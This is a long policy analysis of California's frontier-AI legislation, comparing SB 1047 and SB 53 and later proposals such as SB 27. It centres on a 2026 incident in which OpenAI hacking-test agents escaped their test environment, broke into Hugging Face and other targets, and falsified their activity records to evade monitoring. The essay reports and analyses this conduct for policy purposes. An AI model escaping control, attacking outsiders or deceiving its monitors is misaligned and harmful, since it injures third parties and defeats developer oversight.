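Snow was right about the first three. The second comes closer to applying than it may seem, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evaded their developer's control, both of which SB 53 lists in its definition of catastrophic risk. But the definition also requires harm on a very large scale. The third would have applied if the loss of control had injured even one person.

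The fourth is harder to rule out, because an agent that falsifies its own activity records is plausibly deceiving the developer that monitors it. The law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing hacking, so that exclusion probably doesn't apply. Mission Local describes the reporting rules as covering only incidents outside an evaluation, but the statute's exclusion is narrower than that.

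The answer then depends on whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents had worked together to break into Hugging Face and had concealed some of what they did. That seems to make a billion-dollar attack by such agents more likely than people had thought. But the agents were pursuing a test score, and their attack was far smaller than that. SB 53 doesn't define "materially increased," so both the office's reading and the opposite one are defensible.

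Snow also gave the office's view before METR published its findings in late August. If he didn't yet know about the falsified records, he had less reason to take the deception category seriously.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Incident reports are confidential and the law gives the state no power to inspect companies, so even she could not easily find out.

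### Would SB 1047 have covered the attack?

Wiener said SB 1047 would have covered the incident because several of its provisions could have applied. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he told Mission Local. He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right. His claim is strongest for incident reporting and weaker for audits and liability. It also depends on OpenAI's experimental models having been large and costly enough to be covered models, which is likely but not publicly confirmed.

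SB 1047 would have required developers to report when a model did something on its own that no user had requested, or when their technical controls failed critically. The attack seems to fit both descriptions, neither of which required deception, an injury or a billion dollars of damage. The event did have to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about scale that it could make under SB 53. But SB 1047 would have given the company less room to avoid reporting the attack.

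It might also have required an earlier report, because the 72-hour deadline could have started before OpenAI confirmed an incident. According to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May. If those signs had been serious enough, a report would have been due before the attack on Hugging Face. It is hard to say whether they were, because the outside investigators agreed to look only at the period from June 26 to July 13.

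Those investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. They had access only because OpenAI chose to give it. Under SB 1047, the company could not have excluded its safeguards from the annual audit.

An audit might not have prevented the attack. The first auditor might not have finished by July and would have had no binding state rules to follow. Even if the audit had been finished, the auditor might have approved a testing environment that later proved easy to escape. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that with SB 1047 in force, California "could have started to work around things like setting up mandatory audits." A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have moved state AI policy forward by about two years.

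SB 1047's shutdown requirement might not have helped much either, because a company can't use a shutdown mechanism to stop an attack it doesn't know about. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it days later.

To hold OpenAI liable, the Attorney General would have had to show that it had violated one of the bill's duties, not just that the attack had happened. The ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk didn't apply to use solely for "reasonable evaluation," and OpenAI would have said that its hacking test qualified. The state could have replied that a test in an insecure environment isn't reasonable. It could also have relied on the duties that began before training, including the duty to implement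 a safety protocol. But all these duties concerned critical harms, and OpenAI could have argued that a break-in at one company was much less serious than that.

If the state had won under SB 1047, and the computing used to train the model had cost $400 million, a first violation that damaged property or led to its theft could have cost OpenAI up to $40 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. Neither bill would have given Hugging Face a new right to sue.

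### How the bill's opponents replied

Newsom's office rejected the idea that the veto had left California unprepared. His spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that the question ignored SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." But the law's yearly review doesn't cover the definition of an incident, and that definition was the problem in July.

Most of the members of Congress who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 declined to comment or did not respond. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still thought regulation should be federal and called for an AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blamed for the incident.

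In 2024 Khanna signed a letter that criticized SB 1047 for its attention to hypothetical risks. Two years later he wanted the government to regulate how companies train their models, which responds more directly to the agent view than anything in the bill. As in 2024, he said he preferred a federal law, but Congress has still not passed one.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter SB 53

On August 21, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. The company wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger security throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a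 company's internal controls.

The Hugging Face attack was not reportable under SB 53 mainly because it did less harm than the law requires. A model that killed someone during a test would already have triggered a report, so extending the law to models under test would not have been enough. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident would make more difference, because it would include conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, even if nobody was hurt.

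That definition closely fits July's attack but leaves out similar events. If an agent took over OpenAI's own computers and switched off the monitoring there, it would not be a serious incident under OpenAI's wording, because no third party would be involved. Yet it might be a better warning of a future loss of control than July's attack. An attack in which an agent deleted another company's files without revealing any secrets might not count either.

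OpenAI had its own reasons to make the proposal, since it had already disclosed the attack and a new rule would also apply to its competitors. Still, a developer was asking for legal duties over models that had no customers, which fits the agent view.

### The state sues OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that it misled the public about how carefully it tested them.

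California Attorney General Bonta says the agents' attack lasted about two and a half days, after weeks in which OpenAI ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. He says OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. He also lists other targets of its agents, including OpenAI's own infrastructure and foreign government databases that held health information. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

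Bonta sued under two much older and more general laws rather than under SB 53. California's unfair competition law forbids business practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent," and the state's public nuisance law lets officials act against conditions that endanger a large part of the community. He is seeking civil penalties and a court order making OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly dangerous ones.

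OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. He also said the company had cooperated constructively with the Attorney General's office, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Bonta's complaint about the subpoenas.

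Bonta's argument combines the two views of AI in an unusual way. He describes models that deceive their monitors and attack outsiders, and he quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear an irreversible loss of control. But he dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." His case depends on the attack being foreseeable, because it would be harder to blame the company if nobody could have expected the agents to escape.

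He also alleges that the models are unpredictable, which is compatible with this claim. A zookeeper can't predict what a tiger will do on a particular afternoon, but can foresee that it may leave an unlocked cage. A court could hold OpenAI responsible on that reasoning without deciding whether an AI model is more like a tool or an animal.

### How older laws can fill the gap

SB 53 created no new liability for harm that a model causes, but it did not protect developers from the laws that already applied to every business. In his suit, Bonta is trying to use two of those laws against a frontier developer.

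Under the unfair competition law, the state can challenge misleading statements without proving that a model injured anyone. Bonta can argue that OpenAI falsely claimed that it tested models in secure environments with constant oversight. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, and judges have some freedom in how they count violations. If a judge counted one for each of 40,000 Californians who received a misleading statement, the maximum would be $100 million.

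The same law could also make SB 53 relevant to the case again. A business practice can be "unlawful" because it violates another statute, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If one of those policies was a promise in its frontier AI framework, breaking it would violate SB 53 even though the attack was not reportable. The state would have to identify the promise and show that OpenAI broke it.

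Public nuisance law concerns the danger itself. Bonta argues that anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet must bear the cost of protection against OpenAI's experiments. There is some precedent for using this law against companies that knew their products were dangerous. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to end a California case over lead paint. An appeals court had largely upheld a finding that they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it could poison children. Bonta's nuisance claim may be harder to prove because most of the harm he fears from OpenAI's tests has not happened, while the lead paint was already on the walls of many houses.

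These laws have no compute threshold and don't require 50 casualties, so they apply to some conduct that SB 53 misses. They are a poor substitute for rules on testing, though. A developer can't learn from a word like "unfair" how secure a test environment must be, and the state may have to wait years for a judge to decide. A court order against OpenAI would also not bind Anthropic or Meta. Pusateri's complaint about being singled out is therefore a better argument for a general law than for leaving OpenAI alone.

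### Newsom's change of position

On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. He convened four outside experts to advise on the state's AI safety laws, and his administration published an 85-page report of recommendations on November 18. Legislators questioned AI executives at a hearing in October and called for a "comprehensive" set of rules (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

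The recommendations would be stricter than either of Wiener's bills in several ways. The table uses the summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets safety standards | The developer, subject to reasonable care | The developer | The state |
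| Outside checks | An audit every year | None required | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut a model down | No requirement | Developers need verified containment plans, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Self-improving AI | The developer's tests must consider it | No specific rule | The state can cap its development and use |

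Newsom had not mentioned AI acting on its own in his veto message or when he signed SB 53. His office now warned that, without stronger oversight, people might lose control of how AI develops. It cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments.

The order also directed agencies to speed up work on two laws that Newsom had recently signed. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. As his office describes them, these laws make it easier to find a qualified auditor, and the recommendations would add a requirement to use one.

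Supporters described the recommendations differently. In Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), which reprints a release from the governor's office, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praises the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement. The office's own summary describes a power to cap it. Unlike a ban, a cap would let companies continue within limits.

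### SB 27 and limits on self-improving AI

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, the first day of the new legislative session. Its sponsors are Bonta, who had sued OpenAI three weeks earlier, and two groups that had sponsored SB 53, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

The bill would make large frontier developers publish monthly reports on how much of their computing power goes to reducing risks, to research and development, and to serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent evaluators would check the figures. The bill would also cap the computing power that developers use to build more capable systems. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the cap as a limit on the share of computing power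 that the largest labs can devote to recursive self-improvement, and reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs.

The Office of Emergency Services, which had found nothing to report in July, would gain several powers over these companies:

- setting limits on computing, which Focal News says it would adjust every quarter
- delaying or restricting a company's internal use of models that automate AI research
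- requiring a company to spend a minimum share of its computing on reducing risks

Before using any of these powers, the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

SB 1047 and SB 53 use computing power only to determine when their rules apply, while SB 27 would restrict the computing itself to slow the development of more powerful AI. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls the limits "speed limits." The power over internal use is especially close to the agent view because it would apply to models that nobody outside the company can use.

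A limit on the share of computing might slow a company less than it seems. Suppose a company has a million chips and the state lets it use half of them for self-improving AI. If the company buys another million, it can use a million chips for that purpose instead of 500,000 and still obey the limit. The office could lower the share at its next quarterly review, but it would have to keep lowering it as the company bought more chips.

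The categories would also be hard to separate. An agent that repairs the software used to train models may be doing routine maintenance or helping to build its own successor. OpenAI might have counted the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face attack as work on reducing risks, because it was meant to find out what the models could do. A minimum share for such work would not by itself have made that test safer. The independent checks would therefore have to cover the purpose of each computation as well as the number of chips it used.

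### The other December bills

SB 27 was one of more than a dozen AI bills that legislators introduced as the session opened, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). One proposal would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control. That would be a sharp change from 2024, when the Legislature removed even the threat of perjury charges from SB 1047. The proposal's effect would depend on whether prosecutors had to prove that a developer was reckless. If they didn't, a company that tested its models thoroughly and reported every escape might be more likely to be prosecuted than one that rarely checked.

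Another bill would place outside experts in the largest AI companies. Focal News describes them as state evaluators, while PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) calls them independent safety auditors. Either way, they could watch tests as they happened, which annual auditors can't do. In July, such an expert might have noticed the escape before Hugging Face did, though OpenAI's own staff missed it.

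Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, proposed state safety standards and mandatory evaluations. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the senators' package also includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium would be stricter than the adjustable caps that other accounts of SB 27 describe.

Some of the new proposals deal with more familiar problems. Data Governance Signal reports that Bonta also backed a bill to ban the sale of sensitive personal data for training AI. That bill is about privacy, so the case for it doesn't depend on models acting on their own.

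### What Newsom and Becerra support

Newsom said on December 1 that he would issue an executive order the following week "amplifying" the new safety bills. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Newsom wanted agencies to begin preparing before the bills became law. He said four legislators had drafted bills based on his administration's recommendations, but he didn't name the legislators. He clearly supports a power to cap self-improving AI, but his remarks did not endorse every provision in SB 27.

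Newsom also hoped for a special session, which would let the new laws take effect sooner. He had little time to arrange one because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra was due to take office in January. The Legislature's regular work on the bills was not expected to begin in earnest until January 4.

Becerra called the November recommendations "a starting point that I will build on." He promised to work quickly with the Legislature on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority." These would restore much of what California gave up between SB 1047 and SB 53, and the shutdown authority could go further than SB 1047 did. But his list does not include limits on self-improving AI, the main purpose of SB 27.

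## Rival explanations for why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed

Newsom's signing message for SB 53 didn't mention his objections to SB 1047, so others have had to explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. Their accounts offer five explanations. Several could be partly true, but they predict different things about the public record.

| Explanation | What the record should show if it is right |
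|---|---|
| The product view persuaded Newsom | He prefers laws about uses to laws about models, in 2025 as in 2024 |
| Companies and senior Democrats blocked costly duties | Expensive and legally risky provisions disappear, whichever view of AI they reflect |
| The expert report gave Newsom grounds to sign | SB 53 follows the report, even where companies disliked its advice |
| Disclosure suited people who disagreed about the danger | Supporters back the same text for incompatible reasons |
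| Federal inaction made a state law more valuable | Something changed in Washington between the two decisions |

### Wiener's account

Wiener gave his explanation three weeks after the signing of SB 53, in Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare. He called SB 1047 "a liability law," shorthand for the Attorney General's power to seek damages, and said, "That didn't fly." He began SB 53 with the public computing cluster and the whistleblower protections because they were the least controversial parts of the old bill.

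Wiener also thinks misconceptions about SB 1047 hurt the bill. In 2023 he published an outline and texted it to investors and technology executives, including some he expected to dislike it. Almost nobody answered. Some people who later opposed the bill saw a draft before its introduction and called it reasonable. The bill drew little discussion for about three months after he introduced it. Then several prominent Twitter accounts attacked it, and he says both sides began describing a far more sweeping bill than the one he had written.

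Wiener's account supports more than one explanation. SB 1047 may have failed because of what its liability provisions would have cost companies, or because people imagined it contained things it didn't. Wiener addressed both problems in 2025, so SB 53's passage doesn't show which change mattered more.

### Did the product view persuade Newsom?

Some supporters of SB 1047 expected Newsom to act on the reasoning in his veto message. Mowshowitz predicted that he would turn to regulating particular uses of AI, and that companies would have to stop their systems from doing a growing list of things. The table shows what Newsom did with some disputed bills on AI and automation.

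| Bill | Trigger | Main demand | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless trucks, 2023 and 2024 | Use | A human operator in heavy vehicles | Vetoed both times |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Model size | Reasonable care, audits and shutdown capability | Vetoed |
| SB 7, 2025 | Use | Human involvement in firing and discipline, and notice to workers | Vetoed |
| Children's chatbots, 2025 | Use | Broad restrictions on chatbots for minors | Vetoed |
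| SB 243, 2025 | Use | Chatbot disclosures, and protections for minors and suicidal users | Signed |
| SB 53, 2025 | Model size | Disclosure and incident reports | Signed |

Driverless heavy trucks are a very clear example of a high-risk setting, yet Newsom rejected the truck bills. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) describes the bills as a priority of the Teamsters union.

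SB 7 would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). In a veto message that the National Law Review quotes, Newsom complained that it would impose notices on businesses "using even the most innocuous tools." He had made almost the same complaint about SB 1047, saying it applied strict standards to "the most basic functions." SB 1047 regulated models and SB 7 regulated a use of AI, so what triggered each bill's rules can't explain why he objected to both in this way.

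Newsom's treatment of two chatbot bills more closely resembles his treatment of Wiener's SB 1047 and SB 53. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that he feared Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill might effectively ban minors from using chatbots altogether. He vetoed that bill but signed SB 243, a lighter bill on a similar subject.

These are contested bills and not a fair sample. Most of the 18 AI laws Newsom signed in 2024 concerned a particular use, so he may well have preferred such laws. But a bill's trigger didn't determine whether he signed or vetoed it. His office also took part in the 2025 negotiations over SB 53, during which smaller models were dropped from the bill but the compute threshold stayed. If size had been his main objection, he could have used those negotiations to address it.

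Committed supporters of the product view don't think they won, either. *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the 2025 laws better than SB 1047 but says some of them repeat its "major mistake" of burdening models instead of applications. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz liked SB 53's allowances for startups but also objected to "regulating how the technology is developed," according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

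A weaker version of this explanation fits better. Newsom may dislike rules that burden harmless uses but tolerate them when the burden is small. If so, the size of the burden mattered more to the outcome than any theory of where AI's dangers come from.

### Did companies block the costly parts?

After the veto, CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence* listed the Chamber's unresolved complaints about SB 1047, including liability, full shutdowns, cloud computing and the effect on open-source developers. SB 53 dropped the provisions behind the first three. Lily Li, a lawyer, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that penalties and audits were important differences between the bills.

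Opposition also weakened as the bills' requirements shrank, at least among AI companies. In 2024, 165 companies and organizations registered against SB 1047, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025). After Newsom signed SB 53, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was "pleased" that the law created a path toward harmonization with federal rules. But trade groups that represent some of the same companies had asked for a veto, so this praise may partly have been politeness after a defeat.

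The provisions that survived are stronger evidence. SB 53 contains more about models that deceive developers or evade their control than SB 1047 did, despite the Chamber of Progress's objection that such risks were too abstract. If opponents had mainly been fighting the agent view, this language should have been among the first to be cut. But it may also have survived because describing a danger in a company document costs a developer less than being liable for it.

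Some of the cuts fit the cost explanation less well if cost means only money. Reporting a theft of model weights takes little staff time, and no developer would have needed an auditor until 2030. But these provisions would have exposed companies to scrutiny, and reports and audits can become evidence in court. The explanation works better if cost includes that exposure, though SB 53 didn't remove all of it. Li noted that consumers might use a company's own disclosures to argue that it had deceived them.

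In the fall of 2025, Newsom also signed a law that made lawsuits easier. AB 316 stops defendants from escaping responsibility by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't set out what precautions developers must take, so it required much less of them than SB 1047 would have.

It is hard to measure how much lobbying contributed to this. Wiener was negotiating with technology companies two days before the Appropriations Committee's vote in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). But he had given up liability before the detailed bill's first hearing. Companies didn't need to lobby against a provision that Wiener already expected to lose, so lobbying records would understate their influence.

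### What political science predicts

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington. They found that the better-funded side did not reliably win and that defenders of existing policy had a large advantage because they could stop a proposal at any of several stages. Advocates also rarely managed to change how everyone else understood an issue.

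SB 1047 fits the finding about existing policy, since its opponents lost in both houses but then needed to persuade only the governor. The finding about framing is a reason to doubt that Senator Scott Wiener won in 2025 simply by relabeling his bill as a transparency measure. He had presented SB 1047 as modest too. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) summarizes SB 1047 supporters' argument that the bill merely formalized promises most developers had already made, and Wiener's office later said much the same about SB 53. The argument did not win the governor's signature in 2024, but it was more accurate in 2025 because SB 53 mostly did ask for things the companies were already doing.

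Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in several countries, argues instead that business gets its way most easily when voters aren't paying attention. The late cuts to SB 53 are a good example, since they were made in private and nobody claimed responsibility for them. The veto of SB 1047 may not contradict this, even though few state bills get so much publicity. Most of the attention came from the technology industry, politicians and activists, and it is doubtful that many voters would have punished Newsom for a veto.

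Newsom later revived the idea of a shutdown requirement, which Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, connects to public alarm about the AI agents that escaped their tests in 2026. This supports Culpepper's argument and suggests that Newsom's resistance to costly duties depended partly on how much voters cared.

### Donors, ambition and doubt

Many of SB 1047's supporters thought the reasons in the veto message were a pretense. Mowshowitz doubted that a lower size threshold would have made Newsom more likely to sign. He suggested that Newsom was motivated instead by worry about innovation, pressure from industry and a future presidential campaign.

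Astral Codex Ten emphasizes the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall and apparently lobbied against the bill. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors gave over $100,000 each to that campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times. But in the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed limits on "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, so he didn't simply do what the industry asked.

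Newsom may also have agreed with his donors. The Los Angeles Times traces part of his interest in government to a city rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. If he already distrusted regulation, he could have disliked annual audits without being influenced by donations, and wealthy people tend to give to politicians who share their views.

Newsom's remarks suggest he was unsure. Shortly before the veto, he said SB 1047 was one of those bills where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was." Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told KQED that a politician who can't judge a technical bill and hears many people in the industry call it dangerous may decide that "the safer step is just vetoing." On this account, Newsom could put off the decision and ask for advice without settling which view of AI was right.

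Presidential ambition is the hardest motive to test because it could have given Newsom a reason either to sign SB 1047 or to veto it. The Times of San Diego (2025) reported the view that a law with support from AI companies could be an asset in a presidential race. Axios' *Newsom on AI "doomers," Trump and being called "slick"* (2026) describes Newsom as a possible candidate who wants to look progressive without seeming hostile to business. SB 53 suits that aim, but signing SB 1047 might have helped him too. According to Astral Codex Ten, Californians favored SB 1047 by 62 percent to 25 in a 2024 poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

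### Did the experts make the difference?

The governor's expert group clearly affected the timing, since Wiener waited for its report before adding the transparency rules. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) includes an endorsement from all three of the group's leaders.

The choice of leaders probably made that endorsement more useful. Wiener said two of them had opposed SB 1047 and the third was more sympathetic to it. The political scientist Randall Calvert's 1985 article *The Value of Biased Information* showed why a decision-maker may learn more from an adviser with a known bias than from a neutral one. A recommendation that goes against the bias is especially convincing. When former opponents of SB 1047 said California should regulate frontier developers, Newsom could sign a bill without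 appearing to give in to supporters of the earlier one.

But the final law omits the outside verification that the experts considered essential. They wrote in their endorsement that SB 53 "moves us towards" their principles, which is fairly cautious praise. If the report had been the main cause, the law should have followed its advice on verification as well as its advice on disclosure. It seems more likely that the report gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign some law, while the bargaining determined how much that law required.

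New York offers a rough comparison. Governor Kathy Hochul had no equivalent expert report, yet the state's frontier AI bill also lost its ban on dangerous releases before she signed it, so this kind of compromise doesn't require such a report. But the comparison isn't independent, because New York's legislators could copy a law California had already enacted.

### An agreement without a shared theory

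In a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another way to reach a compromise. He argued that people often agree on a particular result without agreeing on the principle behind it. One person may want to protect an endangered species because nature has value in itself, another because the species might yield a medicine. Both can support the same law without settling their disagreement. Sunstein thought this helped divided societies make decisions, partly because nobody has to give up a deeply held belief.

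SB 53's supporters had very different reasons for backing it. The advocacy group Tech Oversight California praised it for helping people hold technology executives "accountable for their products." The AI Futures Project worried about systems that might escape control. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project called transparency requirements "evidence-generating policy" that would help lawmakers learn which harms to address later. Six months after signing the bill, Newsom told Axios, "I'm not a 'doomer,'" though the law covers models that evade human control.

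Such agreements usually leave out the disputed question, but SB 53 could include it because the law requires so little of people who doubt the danger. A company that considers loss of control absurd still has to describe how it manages the risk, which may take a few pages. Under SB 1047, a court might have had to decide whether the danger was serious enough to make a release unreasonable, which would have made it much harder for the two sides to leave their disagreement unresolved.

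After the 2024 veto, Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticized SB 1047, suggested breaking it into smaller pieces, such as audits, transparency requirements or whistleblower protections. He thought a serious effort on any one of them would produce "something sensible." Some disappointed supporters warned that the industry would get a much harsher deal next time. Ball's prediction was closer to what happened in 2025.

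SB 1047 also had a mixed coalition, which weakens this explanation. Its supporters included actors worried about AI copies of their voices, a progressive group that wanted public computing, and safety advocates who feared catastrophe. Together they got the bill through both houses. An incompletely theorized agreement can explain why so many people could support SB 53, but not why Newsom rejected a bill with similarly varied support the year before.

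Sunstein described another kind of agreement, in which people accept a general rule without settling what it means in particular cases. SB 53's requirement to report deception that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" is an example, because legislators could pass it without deciding how much risk was enough.

### What changed in Washington?

Inaction by Congress can't by itself explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed SB 53 in 2025, because Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law at the time of either decision. In his veto message, he had already accepted that a California-only approach might be justified without action by Congress. On the Lawfare podcast, Wiener gave the older examples of California's 2018 net neutrality and data privacy laws, neither of which had a federal equivalent seven years later.

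The executive branch's approach to AI safety did change. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he could point to the U.S. AI Safety Institute and its forthcoming guidance. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and in June his administration renamed the institute, dropping the word "safety." A state law therefore had a larger gap to fill than a year earlier, and a Democratic governor had more to gain from the contrast with Trump.

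However, a larger gap would seem to call for a stronger law, and SB 53 became weaker that summer. Events in Washington help explain why Newsom wanted to sign something, but not why legislators removed the audits or narrowed the reporting of stolen weights. A modest law may also have seemed more likely to become a national model, but that is speculation.

### The limits of two bills

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the bill's requirements shrank, the experts published their report, the president changed and some companies softened their positions. With so many changes and only two outcomes, nobody can calculate how much each change mattered. The cost of compliance best explains the differences between the two texts. The expert report and the change of president better explain why Newsom was willing to sign any frontier AI law.

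Evidence from other states only partly helps to choose between these explanations. Illinois passed a law requiring annual audits before OpenAI disclosed the 2026 break-in, so costly duties could pass without a public scandal. None of the largest AI developers has its headquarters there, which fits the idea that California's legislators were more cautious because the industry was local. But Illinois acted after California had shown that companies could operate under a disclosure law, and its audits don't begin until 2028.

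The people offering these explanations also have interests in the matter. Wiener, who says events have vindicated SB 1047, was running for Congress in 2026 with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mission Local. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who also called the veto a mistake, wrote that state's frontier AI bill. Newsom's office has an interest in presenting SB 53 as a better-designed law. None of them can show what Newsom would have done with a different bill.

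The most useful evidence would be drafts and messages from August and September 2025, which are still private. They could show who wanted the audits removed and whether the governor's office made their removal a condition of signing. If it did, the removal would be better evidence of what Newsom would accept than of the industry's influence on the Legislature.
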